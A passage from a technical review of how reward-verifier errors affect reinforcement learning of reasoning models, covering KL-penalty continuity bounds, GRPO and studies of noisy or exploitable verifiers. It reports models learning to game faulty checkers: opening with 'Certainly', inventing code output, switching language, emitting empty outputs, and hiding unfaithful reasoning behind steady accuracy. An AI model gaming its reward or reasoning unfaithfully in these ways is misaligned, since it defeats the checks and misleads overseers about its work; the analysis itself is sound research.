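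An entropy bonus makes the policy continuous again. Xu adds α times the entropy of the next-token distribution at every step. The optimal policy is then unique and gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where Q is the token's value with future entropy bonuses included. If the two reward functions differ by at most ε, the next-token distributions satisfy

$$
d_{TV}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.
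$$

The proof combines the bound on the values, which still holds when the bonus is added, and a bound on how fast the exponential formula's output can change with those values.

Xu proves this only for the entropy bonus. It extends to the KL penalty because of the identity

$$
-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\sum_v\pi(v)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(v).
$$

The KL penalty is an entropy bonus of weight β plus an extra reward for tokens with high probability under the reference model. A marking error doesn't change this extra reward, which therefore cancels in the difference between the reward functions with and without the error. The same bound then applies with β in place of α.

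*The Policy Cliff* calls the KL term a "tie-breaker" that guides training towards the optimal policy closest to the base model. But breaking ties isn't enough to make the policy continuous. When the KL coefficient β is vanishingly small, the optimal policy splits its probability between tied responses in proportion to their probabilities under the base model, but it still jumps to the higher-reward response as soon as an error separates their rewards. The change is gradual only when β is large enough relative to the error.

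### Removing the discount

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. GRPO's objective has no discount (γ = 1), so applying Xu's bound directly gives no guarantee for it.

The factor appears because the theorem allows an error in the reward at every step. A verifier scores a response only once, after it is finished. If we treat the whole response as one action, the error counts once and the bound is ε/(2β), with no discount factor. This doesn't change the objective, because the KL divergence between distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of the token-level divergences along a response.

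The same bound also holds for each next-token choice. After a partial response s, the optimal policy gives token v a probability proportional to

$$
\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)\,e^{V(s,v)/\beta},\qquad V(s,v)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid s,v\big].
$$

The expectation is over all the ways the reference model might complete the response. If every final reward changes by at most ε, V also changes by at most ε. The total variation distance at each position is therefore at most ε/(2β), however many tokens remain.

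### A stable score can hide a change in behaviour

Even without a penalty, a small reward error cannot greatly reduce the optimal policy's score under the true reward. Let y* be the best response under the true reward and ŷ the best under the erroneous one. Then

$$
r(\hat y)\ \ge\ \hat r(\hat y)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat r(y^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ r(y^*)-2\varepsilon.
$$

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because ŷ has the highest erroneous reward. In the example, switching from A to B lowers the true score by 0.01, which is within the limit of 0.04.

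This limit doesn't apply to properties the reward ignores. Suppose A's written reasoning always reflects how the model reached its answer, while B's never does. Without a penalty, the error reduces the share of faithful reasoning from 100% to zero. Anyone checking accuracy would see a drop of one percentage point and might reasonably conclude that nothing important had happened.

With β = 0.1, the honest share falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%. More generally, if every response has a score between 0 and 1 for some property, the average scores under two policies differ by at most the total variation distance between the policies. The bound of ε/(2β) therefore applies to every such property, including unmeasured ones.

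The penalty makes the honest share more predictable in this example, but it also lowers it when the marking is correct, from 100% to 52.5%. How honest the regularized policy is depends heavily on the reference model:

| Share of A in the reference | Share of A with correct marking | Share of A with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% |

The KL penalty protects against the shortcut if the reference model usually reasons honestly, but it preserves the shortcut just as strongly if the reference model usually takes it.

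Continuity also helps little when the reward omits something important. Xu calls a model that exploits such an omission a "clever slacker". For example, it may guess or retrieve an answer and then invent a plausible derivation. Xu proves that a policy optimal for the training reward is suboptimal for the full reward if, in a situation it can reach, one of the best tokens for the training reward would also do better on the missing part. If sound reasoning deserves an extra 0.5 that the verifier never awards, then ε, half the gap between the largest and smallest errors, is 0.25. At β = 0.1, the bound ε/(2β) is 1.25, but total variation distance can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative.

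The KL penalty reduces the effect of deliberate changes to the reward as much as accidental ones, but designers sometimes want a small reward to have a large effect. Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change can make one of several tied actions strictly best, and suggests adding rewards for the right format or for brevity. Without a penalty, a bonus of 0.01 for one of two equally good formats would make the optimal policy always choose it. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the same bonus shifts the balance only from 50–50 to 52.5–47.5.

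### Regularized decision processes

The mathematics behind these results predates reasoning models. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) allows the penalty on the policy to be any strongly convex function, meaning one that curves upwards at least as much as some parabola. It uses a standard result from convex analysis that, with such a penalty, each state has a single best policy, which is Lipschitz in the action values.

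Without a KL penalty, the objective is the expected reward, which is linear in the policy's probabilities. Its maximum is at a corner of the set of possible policies, where one action has all the probability, and a slight change in the reward can move the maximum to a different corner. The KL penalty is strongly convex, so subtracting it curves the objective like a dome, and a slight change in the reward then moves the peak only slightly.

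Either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus can make the objective strictly concave. Geist and colleagues also discuss Tsallis entropy, which gives a policy that varies continuously with the reward but can assign zero probability to poor actions, so continuity doesn't require a penalty that keeps every response possible.

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a regularized process as an ordinary one with the regularizer subtracted from its reward. The regularizer depends on the policy's probabilities. A reward fixed in advance cannot replace it, because some deterministic policy is always optimal for such a reward and the optimum can still jump at ties. In related work, *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* (Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni, 2023) describes policies trained with a penalty for leaving a fixed starting policy as provably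 robust to changes in the reward, and credits this result to Eysenbach and Levine (2022).

Geist and colleagues also show that, under the original reward, the regularized policy falls short of the best possible score by at most the range of the regularizer divided by 1 − γ. The bound is tighter for a KL penalty on a whole response. If the reference model gives the best-scoring responses a combined probability p, the shortfall is at most β log(1/p), which is 1.4β when p is a quarter and 13.8β when p is one in a million. At β = 0.1, the bound for the one-in-a-million case exceeds the entire reward for a correct answer, which is consistent with the earlier calculation that the optimal policy almost never solves such a problem.

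To avoid this cost, Geist and colleagues consider penalizing divergence from the previous policy instead of using a fixed regularizer. Their aim is to reach the original, unregularized optimum through a series of regularized steps. Recipes that periodically reset the reference model do something similar. If training reached the optimum before every reset, the policy after k rounds would be

$$
\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta},
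$$

where π₀ is the original reference. This is the optimum for a single round with coefficient β/k, so the bound on total variation loosens to kε/(2β). In the example with β = 0.1, ten rounds give A a probability of 73% with correct marking and 27% with the error. Each reset makes the slope steeper, and with enough of them the policy again jumps from almost always using A to almost never using it.

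### From the optimum to a trained model

All of these bounds compare optimal policies, which training rarely reaches. Xu acknowledges that the theory describes the true optimum and leaves out the noise from sampling and small-batch updates. Xu also lists the lack of systematic empirical validation as a limitation, although the paper includes some perturbation experiments.

For one prompt, the identity $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ extends the guarantee to policies that are only nearly optimal. If training ends within δ of the highest possible value of J, the trained policy's divergence from π* is at most δ/β. Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation in terms of KL divergence, then puts the two policies at most $\sqrt{\delta/(2\beta)}$ apart. Now compare two runs, one with the correct reward and one with the erroneous reward, each ending within δ of its own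 optimum. Their total variation distance is at most

$$
\frac{\varepsilon}{2\beta}+2\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2\beta}}.
$$

With ε = 0.02, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the first term is 0.10 and the second is 0.14, so the shortfall δ loosens the guarantee more than the reward error ε, which is twenty times as large.

Training may not get that close to the regularized optimum. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, review results for simple decision processes in which the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action. In these processes, the gap to the optimum shrinks roughly as 1/t with training time t without regularization, and exponentially with it. They also prove exponential convergence for some larger processes, but assume exact gradients and policies built from a fixed set of features. A language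 model learns from sampled responses and uses the same weights for every prompt, so neither result shows how close an RLVR run gets to its regularized optimum.

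## How much continuity did the penalties used in practice provide?

The KL coefficients in published recipes guarantee continuity only for very small reward errors. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the bound ε/(2β) is informative only for errors below 0.08. At β = 0.001, the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, the limit is 0.002. A verifier that accepts a wrong answer makes an error of 1, far above both limits. Even a tiny penalty is still useful because it keeps equally rewarded responses in the proportions the reference model gave them. When β is zero, stopping training early can partly replace the penalty.

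### Real coefficients in the bound

Xu presents the continuity theorem as a theoretical foundation for using entropy regularization to stabilize large-scale training. The stability it offers depends on the coefficient β, because the bound is vacuous once the error exceeds 2β.

Each entry in the table is the most, in percentage points, that an error of size ε can change the optimal policy's probability of any kind of behaviour. The entries are calculated from the slightly tighter form of the bound, tanh(ε/(2β)). Like the worked examples below, they are not measurements.

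| Reward error ε | β = 0.04 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.25 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 99.99 |
| 0.1 | 85 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 99.999 | 100 |

The last row covers a wrongly accepted answer. That response's reward is too high by 1 and the other rewards are correct, so ε, half the gap between the largest and smallest errors, is 0.5. At either coefficient, the bound allows behaviour to change almost completely.

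Errors can be smaller if the verifier is inconsistent. If a language-model judge accepts a particular wrong response 1% of the time, that response's expected reward rises by only 0.01 and ε is 0.005. The optimal policy can then shift by at most 6 points at β = 0.04, but by up to 99 at β = 0.001. A rule-based verifier gives the same response the same mark every time, so if it marks a response wrongly, the error on that response is 1, however rare such mistakes are.

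### How a small penalty breaks ties

The bound describes the worst case, and the actual change is often much smaller. Suppose the reference model, on one problem, assigns a total probability of 0.3 to correct responses and 0.003 to wrong responses that the verifier accepts. Both kinds earn a reward of 1, and all other responses earn 0.

Without a penalty, any policy that produces only accepted responses is optimal, whether none or all of them are wrongly accepted. With a penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio of 100 correctly accepted responses to every wrongly accepted one, so about 1% are wrongly accepted. This holds at both β = 0.001 and β = 0.04.

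The protection comes entirely from the reference model. On a harder problem, that model might produce one correct response and 3,000 wrongly accepted ones in a million attempts. The same rule then gives the wrongly accepted responses 99.97% of the probability.

Tie-breaking also works only while the rewards are equal or nearly equal. Suppose the wrongly accepted responses in the first problem receive a stray bonus of 0.01, perhaps because they are shorter and avoid a length penalty. The bonus multiplies their odds relative to the correct responses by $e^{0.01/\beta}$, which is 1.28 at β = 0.04 and about 22,000 at β = 0.001.

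| | Wrongly accepted share, equal rewards | With a bonus of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.04 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| β = 0.001 | 1.0% | 99.5% |
| No penalty | any share is optimal | 100% |

The wrongly accepted responses become more likely than the correct ones when the bonus exceeds β times the natural logarithm of the reference model's odds of a correct response over a wrongly accepted one. If those odds are 100 to 1, the bonus must exceed about 0.18 at β = 0.04, but only about 0.0046 at β = 0.001.

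These figures assume the standard KL divergence. GRPO's usual estimator in effect penalizes the swapped divergence, which changes the shares from 1.3% and 99.5% to 4.2% and 97%. The two coefficients still give very different shares, though the stronger penalty protects somewhat less.

### Stopping early acts as a penalty

Setting β to zero removes the penalty from the objective, but a finite training run never reaches the unpenalized optimum. In an idealized case, the policy it reaches is exactly the optimum for some positive β.

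If each response y to a given prompt has its own parameter θ(y), with π(y) proportional to $e^{\theta(y)}$, then the ordinary gradient of the expected reward with respect to θ(y) is $\pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Equal changes in the parameters can change the policy by unequal amounts. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the policy is to each parameter. Here this cancels the factor π(y) and leaves $r(y)-\bar r$.

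A step of size η therefore adds $\eta(r(y)-\bar r)$ to θ(y). The average $\bar r$ is the same for every response, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. After T steps,

$$
\pi_T(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta T\,r(y)}.
$$

This is the KL-regularized optimum with the starting policy as the reference and β = 1/(ηT). Stopping early therefore acts as a penalty that weakens with every further step. The bound on total variation distance becomes εηT/2, which grows in proportion to the length of training.

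The result is a special case of a known equivalence. In their work on the convergence of regularized policy gradients, Chen and colleagues note that natural gradient steps can be identical to mirror descent, which in this setting maximizes the reward minus a penalty for leaving the current policy. The equivalence requires policies built from fixed features that can represent the action values exactly. Each step has its own penalty, with weight 1/η, and the reference policy is updated after every step.

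With η = 0.1, chosen arbitrarily for illustration, the run passes through β = 0.04 at step 250 and β = 0.001 at step 10,000. In the example with the stray bonus, the verifier accepts 99.99% of responses after about 100 steps. The share of wrongly accepted responses is only 1.3% at step 250, but it passes 50% near step 4,600 and reaches 99.5% at step 10,000. Over that period the average reward rises by only about 0.01, so the reward curve would look flat while the policy went from mostly correct responses to mostly wrong ones.

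An explicit penalty with a fixed reference stops this decline, but only after enough steps. Adding it to the same calculation gives an effective coefficient of

$$
\beta_T=\frac{\beta}{1-(1-\eta\beta)^T},
$$

meaning that the policy after T steps is the optimum for a penalty of $\beta_T$.

| Steps (η = 0.1) | No penalty | β = 0.001 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.040 | 0.0405 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.0105 | 0.041 |
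| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0016 | 0.040 |

For the first thousand steps, a penalty of 0.001 makes almost no difference because stopping early already restrains the policy far more. A penalty of 0.04 matters early and then holds the effective coefficient near 0.04. These step counts don't carry over to real runs, which use different step sizes, but there too a penalty starts to matter once 1/(ηT) has fallen to about β.

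### What resetting the reference does to the guarantee

With a fixed reference, the bound at a given β holds however long training lasts. If the reference is reset after each stage, the effective coefficient falls to β/k after k stages, provided each stage reaches its optimum. R1-Zero's schedule has 26 stages, so its β of 0.001 would act like a β of about 0.00004, and the bound would be informative only for errors below 0.00008.

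If each stage stops far short of its optimum, a KL penalty hardly matters when the reference is periodically reset. In the idealized run with η = 0.1, the effective coefficient after 10,400 steps is 0.00096 with no penalty, 0.00098 with β = 0.001 and R1-Zero's resets, and 0.0015 with β = 0.001 and a fixed reference. The resets therefore remove nearly all of the small protection that the penalty would have given with a fixed reference.

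Resets also make the optimal policy depend on past errors. Suppose the stray bonus raises the wrongly accepted share to 99.5% at β = 0.001, and the developers then find and remove the bonus. With the original reference, the optimum returns to 1%. If the reference was reset before the fix, however, the new reference favours the wrongly accepted responses by about 220 to 1. The rewards are tied again, so the penalty breaks the tie in favour of those responses and the optimum stays at 99.5%.

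### How GRPO departs from the idealized run

GRPO learns from a small group of sampled responses for each prompt. If wrong responses that the grader accepts have a probability of 0.003, about 98% of groups of eight contain none. When one appears, the update raises its probability sharply. The ratio between two equally rewarded kinds of response therefore drifts randomly, whereas exact updates would keep it constant. An explicit penalty pulls the ratio back towards its reference value, while stopping early only limits how long it can drift.

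GRPO also doesn't use natural gradients. The ordinary gradient retains the factor π(y), so among equally rewarded responses the common ones gain faster than the rare ones. If we treat the correct and wrongly accepted responses in the example as one response each, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.003, the wrongly accepted share falls from 1% to below 0.01% by the time an exact ordinary-gradient run reaches 99.99% acceptance. That is better than the regularized optimum, but only because the reference favoured the correct response. If the probabilities were reversed, the correct response would almost disappear.

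Normalizing the advantages reduces continuity more. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is at most 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1, so the effective β is at most half its stated value in units of the original reward.

The problem is worse when every response in a group is accepted. Suppose four of eight responses earn 1 and the other four earn 1.01 because of a stray bonus. The mean is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four answers had been wrong and four right. A bonus of 0.0001 would also give these advantages, apart from a small difference caused by the constant that implementations commonly add to the denominator.

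Even β = 0.04 is too weak to counter this. If the reference uses the two kinds equally, an advantage gap of 2 gives the favoured kind about 99% of the probability under GRPO's usual estimator, and practically all of it under the standard KL divergence. With no bonus, the split is 50–50. So even with a penalty, an arbitrarily small error can make GRPO's target policy jump. *DAPO*'s filter avoids this particular case by discarding groups in which every answer is right, and Dr. GRPO avoids it by not dividing by the standard deviation.

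Finally, a language model's responses share parameters, so an update on one problem changes the probabilities on others. A shortcut that is common on some problems can spread to problems where it is rare. The formula for $\pi_T$ therefore cannot give an effective β for a real run. It explains why a run without a penalty might stay near its starting policy for a while, but experiments are needed to measure how near.

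### How far do unpenalized runs move?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO, using a reward for success and no KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate given responses. In the language experiments, they trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier performance, while the SFT models lost much more.

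The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted the amount of forgetting. A quadratic fit to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language experiments and 96% in a small image-classification task. GRPO reached the same accuracy as SFT with a smaller divergence.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. One that sampled from the current model but learned only from correct responses behaved much like GRPO. Another that used fixed examples, including wrong ones, behaved more like SFT. These results suggest that the smaller drift comes from sampling from the current model rather than from learning from mistakes.

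The SFT models started at a disadvantage, however, because they imitated maths solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and science answers by GPT-4o, which are both quite unlike a 3-billion-parameter Qwen. GRPO drifted less than SFT did on this text, but that doesn't mean its drift was small in absolute terms. The GRPO runs also made only one pass through the data. Shenfeld and colleagues say that large models cannot easily be trained to convergence this way, so some of GRPO's closeness to the base model may come from stopping early.

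Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with rewards of 0 and 1, policy gradient training converges to whichever fully successful policy has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. The proof assumes a restricted family of policies and nearly exact updates, and they acknowledge that neural networks generally don't form such a family. In the image task, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence forgot even less than GRPO, which suggests that GRPO did not find the closest solution.

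Even if the theorem held exactly, it would provide only tie-breaking, like a vanishingly small β. In the example, the wrongly accepted share would be 1%, but any bonus for those responses would raise the optimal share to 100%.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that the clipping in recipes such as *DAPO* limits the KL divergence of each update when β is zero, if the steps are small. Their DAPO run showed a bounded change in divergence. But if small updates keep the same direction, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so 100 steps of 0.0002 nats each could produce a divergence of about 2 nats.

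### Few changed weights, many changed answers

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights stayed the same. After SFT, only 6% to 15% did. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with a KL penalty and 68.8% without one, so the penalty made almost no difference by this measure.

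The share of weights that appear unchanged depends heavily on rounding. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format too coarse to record very small changes. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, a threshold that can miss real changes in small weights. Zhu and colleagues used a test suited to the format and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated training in the more precise float32 format and obtained models that performed equally well but had almost no unchanged weights.

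Reinforcement learning evidently makes small changes to many weights, but we can infer little from that about how far the policy moves. In the image task, three measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for KL divergence.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the next-token probabilities of trained and original models at every position in responses written by the trained models. For Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO and no KL penalty, the probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions. For SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained recipe, the figure was above 98%. The recipes also differ in clipping, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty. Where the DAPO model's predictions changed substantially, its most likely token was among the original model's top three over 80%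 of the time.

The remaining positions account for nearly all of the DAPO model's accuracy gain on AIME 2024. The team had the DAPO model generate solutions but, at some positions where the two models disagreed, replaced its tokens with ones sampled from the original model. Replacing about 10% of the tokens, or 173 per response, cut accuracy from 44.8% to below 8.5%, close to the original model's 8.2%. Conversely, inserting an average of 280 of the DAPO model's tokens into the original model's responses raised accuracy to over 44%.

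A policy can therefore stay close to the initial policy on most tokens and still be far from it over whole responses, and the bound ε/(2β) applies to whole responses. The total variation distance between two models is at least the difference in their probabilities of answering correctly, so the accuracies of the original and DAPO models imply an average distance of at least 0.37 on these problems. Most of that change is the improvement training was meant to produce, but a reward error could act through the same small set of tokens.

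## How do trained models respond to errors in the reward?

Flipping a large share of the rewards at random often does little harm to RLVR. Errors that depend on what the model writes can ruin its accuracy, even if they are rare when training starts. They can also change how the model answers while leaving its accuracy almost the same. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a KL penalty makes these changes gradual, as the continuity theorems predict.

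### Xu's runs with a modified reward

Xu trained three versions of a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate learned reward model for each. The first version was a baseline, the second used a slightly modified safety reward model, and the third left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had struggled to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes shifted the results on safety and human-value benchmarks, which Xu considers strong evidence that a small change to the reward can change the policy substantially.

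Xu doesn't report repeating the runs with different seeds, so some or all of the shift could be ordinary variation between runs. (A seed fixes a run's random choices, such as which responses the model samples.) *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which the same training setup collapsed with five of ten seeds. At that rate, two runs with the same reward would end differently half the time.

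Xu also does not report how much the safety reward changed. The theorems relate the change in the policy to the size of the change in the reward, so a large shift in behaviour is surprising only if the reward changed very little. Removing prompts differs from changing the reward, because it changes what the model practises on but not how the reward models score its responses.

Xu reports only one set of training parameters, with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and normalized advantages, and no run without the KL penalty. At that coefficient, the bound allows a reward error of 0.01 to cause almost any shift, and normalization can magnify even smaller differences. The results are compatible with the theorems, but a much smaller shift would have been too.

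### Random flips keep the ranking

Studies of faulty verifiers in RLVR usually state the size of the error, but many of them flip rewards at random, which is a weak test of continuity. Suppose a response's true reward r is 1 or 0 and the verifier reports the opposite with probability p. The expected reward is

$$
(1-p)\,r+p\,(1-r)=p+(1-2p)\,r.
$$

If a 0/1 reward is flipped with probability p = 0.4, a correct response earns 0.6 on average and a wrong one earns 0.4. Correct responses rank above wrong ones for any p below one half, and responses that tied before still tie. The set of optimal policies therefore stays the same when there is no KL penalty.

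Yet this error is large by the theorems' measure. The noise lowers the expected reward of correct responses and raises that of wrong ones, each by 0.4, so ε is 0.4. A much smaller error could make the optimal policy switch completely if it favoured one of two tied methods.

The ranking also stays the same when false positives and false negatives have different rates, as long as the two rates add up to less than 1. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that the expected reward is then $\rho_0+(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r$, where $\rho_0$ is the false-positive rate and $\rho_1$ the false-negative rate.

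Random noise weakens the signal. In the divisor example, the model is right a quarter of the time, and GRPO's advantages for correct and wrong responses differ by 2.31. If 40% of verdicts are flipped at random, the verifier accepts 45% of responses, and in large groups the average difference falls to about 0.40. Updates still favour correct responses on average, but only about a sixth as strongly, so training takes longer.

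A KL penalty makes random noise in the reward more harmful. Flipping a random fraction p of rewards shrinks the expected gap between correct and incorrect answers by a factor of 1 − 2p, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL coefficient β by 1 − 2p. With unnormalized rewards and β = 0.04, 40% flips raise the effective coefficient to 0.2. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal policy's success rate then falls from almost 100% to 60%. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Rate or Fate?* by Rad, Filom and colleagues reports a similar result. In its model, moderate noise only slows learning when there is no regularization, but with a KL penalty, training settles at a point that depends on the noise.

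### How much random noise can training tolerate?

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for 40% of the maths questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% after training with clean rewards. With rewards flipped for half the questions, the model didn't learn.

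For some questions, Lv and colleagues flipped the reward of every answer, so wrong answers earned more than correct ones. Correct answers still earned more, but only on average across all questions. Qwen could learn with 40% of the questions flipped because all questions train the same weights, and the unflipped 60% had more influence than the rest. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

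The survey's other results vary just as much. In a study of code generation, flipping the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups lowered validation reward by at most 2 points, while flipping them for 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. In another study, random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending partly on the model. That study's KL penalty could explain some of the loss, but so could its lack of clipping, since a short test with clipping restored recovered about 6 points.

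The direction of the errors matters too. Rad and colleagues compared two noisy verifiers for code that both shrank the expected reward gap to 0.3. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives. Noise evidently affects training in ways that the expected reward gap doesn't measure.

### Errors that depend on the response

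Real verifiers often repeat the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe a maths checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. In another audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and most of these differed from the reference answer in language, formatting or notation. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid such errors.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested several errors of this kind on sums of decimal numbers. They used DAPO to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which solved about 20% of the problems before training and 90% after training with a correct verifier.

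| Verifier error | What the models learned | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | To avoid the format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Qwen answered in Chinese; OLMo added repetitive words that fooled the language detector | Slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | To give approximate answers | Plateau |
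| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | To open with the word, followed by mostly sound working | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | To write code-like text with an invented output | Collapse |

Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. Training plateaus once the verifier accepts nearly every response, because the responses within most groups then receive identical rewards.

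Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the model already used the trigger phrase and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average, as measured by their mean true advantage. Frequent phrases led to collapse when this mean was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative mean usually disappeared.

The verifier's error rate at the start of training poorly predicted final accuracy. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the range of accepted approximate answers to one side of the correct value, the verifier made fewer errors at first, but final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. Rewarding errors in only one direction apparently taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

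The continuity bound helps explain why a low error rate can be misleading. An error rate is an average over the responses the model currently writes, while ε depends on the largest errors for any response, however rare.

A KL penalty might still prevent the collapse if the reference model produces correct responses more often than wrongly accepted ones, because the penalty would keep the two in the same proportion. DAPO has no KL penalty, so the experiments with it don't test this prediction.

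Language-model judges can cause similar failures without any deliberately added error. In one study in the survey, the judge accepted generic openings, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In the experiment where five of ten seeds collapsed, most of the collapsed models settled within about 170 steps on producing empty outputs, which the judge accepted.

Some systematic errors are hard to exploit. Incomplete tests for a set of programming problems raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points. In another study, Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

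Errors in the reward can reduce a model's accuracy even when correct responses still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a verifier that accepted 20% of wrong responses and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after. With two different corrections to the gradient, it rose to 31.2% and 31.9% instead, so the model could still learn from these rewards when the algorithm accounted for the errors.

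### Rewards with no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards at random. After training with GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

In theory, such a reward gives no reason to change the policy, because every response has the same expected reward. Without a KL penalty, every policy is optimal, and with any positive β, the reference model is the only optimum. The 21.4-point gain must therefore come from the training process acting on what the model could already do. Because accuracy can change this much without any useful signal, experiments with altered rewards need a control.

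Researchers disagree about the cause of the gain. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which they say can strengthen behaviors learned in pretraining. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) agrees that clipping matters, because clipping causes the average change in entropy when rewards are random.

Others suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.60% of cases, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. On problems that the models were unlikely to have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same memorization in Qwen3-8B, but not in LLaMA or OLMo.

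Some of the gain may also come from a weak baseline. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the Qwen base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat template, and training with random rewards largely restores the score they get without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of better reasoning, a trained model should at least beat ordinary prompting with worked examples, which requires no training.

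Memorization and prompting have not fully explained the effects of random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews conflicting results, including experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement or made reasoning worse. Yet Mao and colleagues obtained a large gain outside the Qwen family by training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless token sequences, accompanied by an instruction to solve a maths problem. The model's accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The effect depended strongly on the instruction, which suggests that training had made an existing ability easier to use.

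### The same accuracy can hide different behaviour

Most of these studies measure how an error affects accuracy, but the theorems concern the whole policy, which can respond very differently. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen still improved at arithmetic, only more slowly, but it switched from English to Chinese. Its total variation distance from a model trained with a correct verifier would be close to 1, because the two models would almost never answer in the same language.

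Egashira and colleagues saw a similar split when they tried to fix the problem by using a correct verifier at some training steps. Using it at one step in ten mostly prevented the plateaus, and using it at every second step prevented the collapse. But the models usually kept producing the trigger, because it still earned a reward whenever the faulty verifier was used and no longer stopped them from solving the problem.

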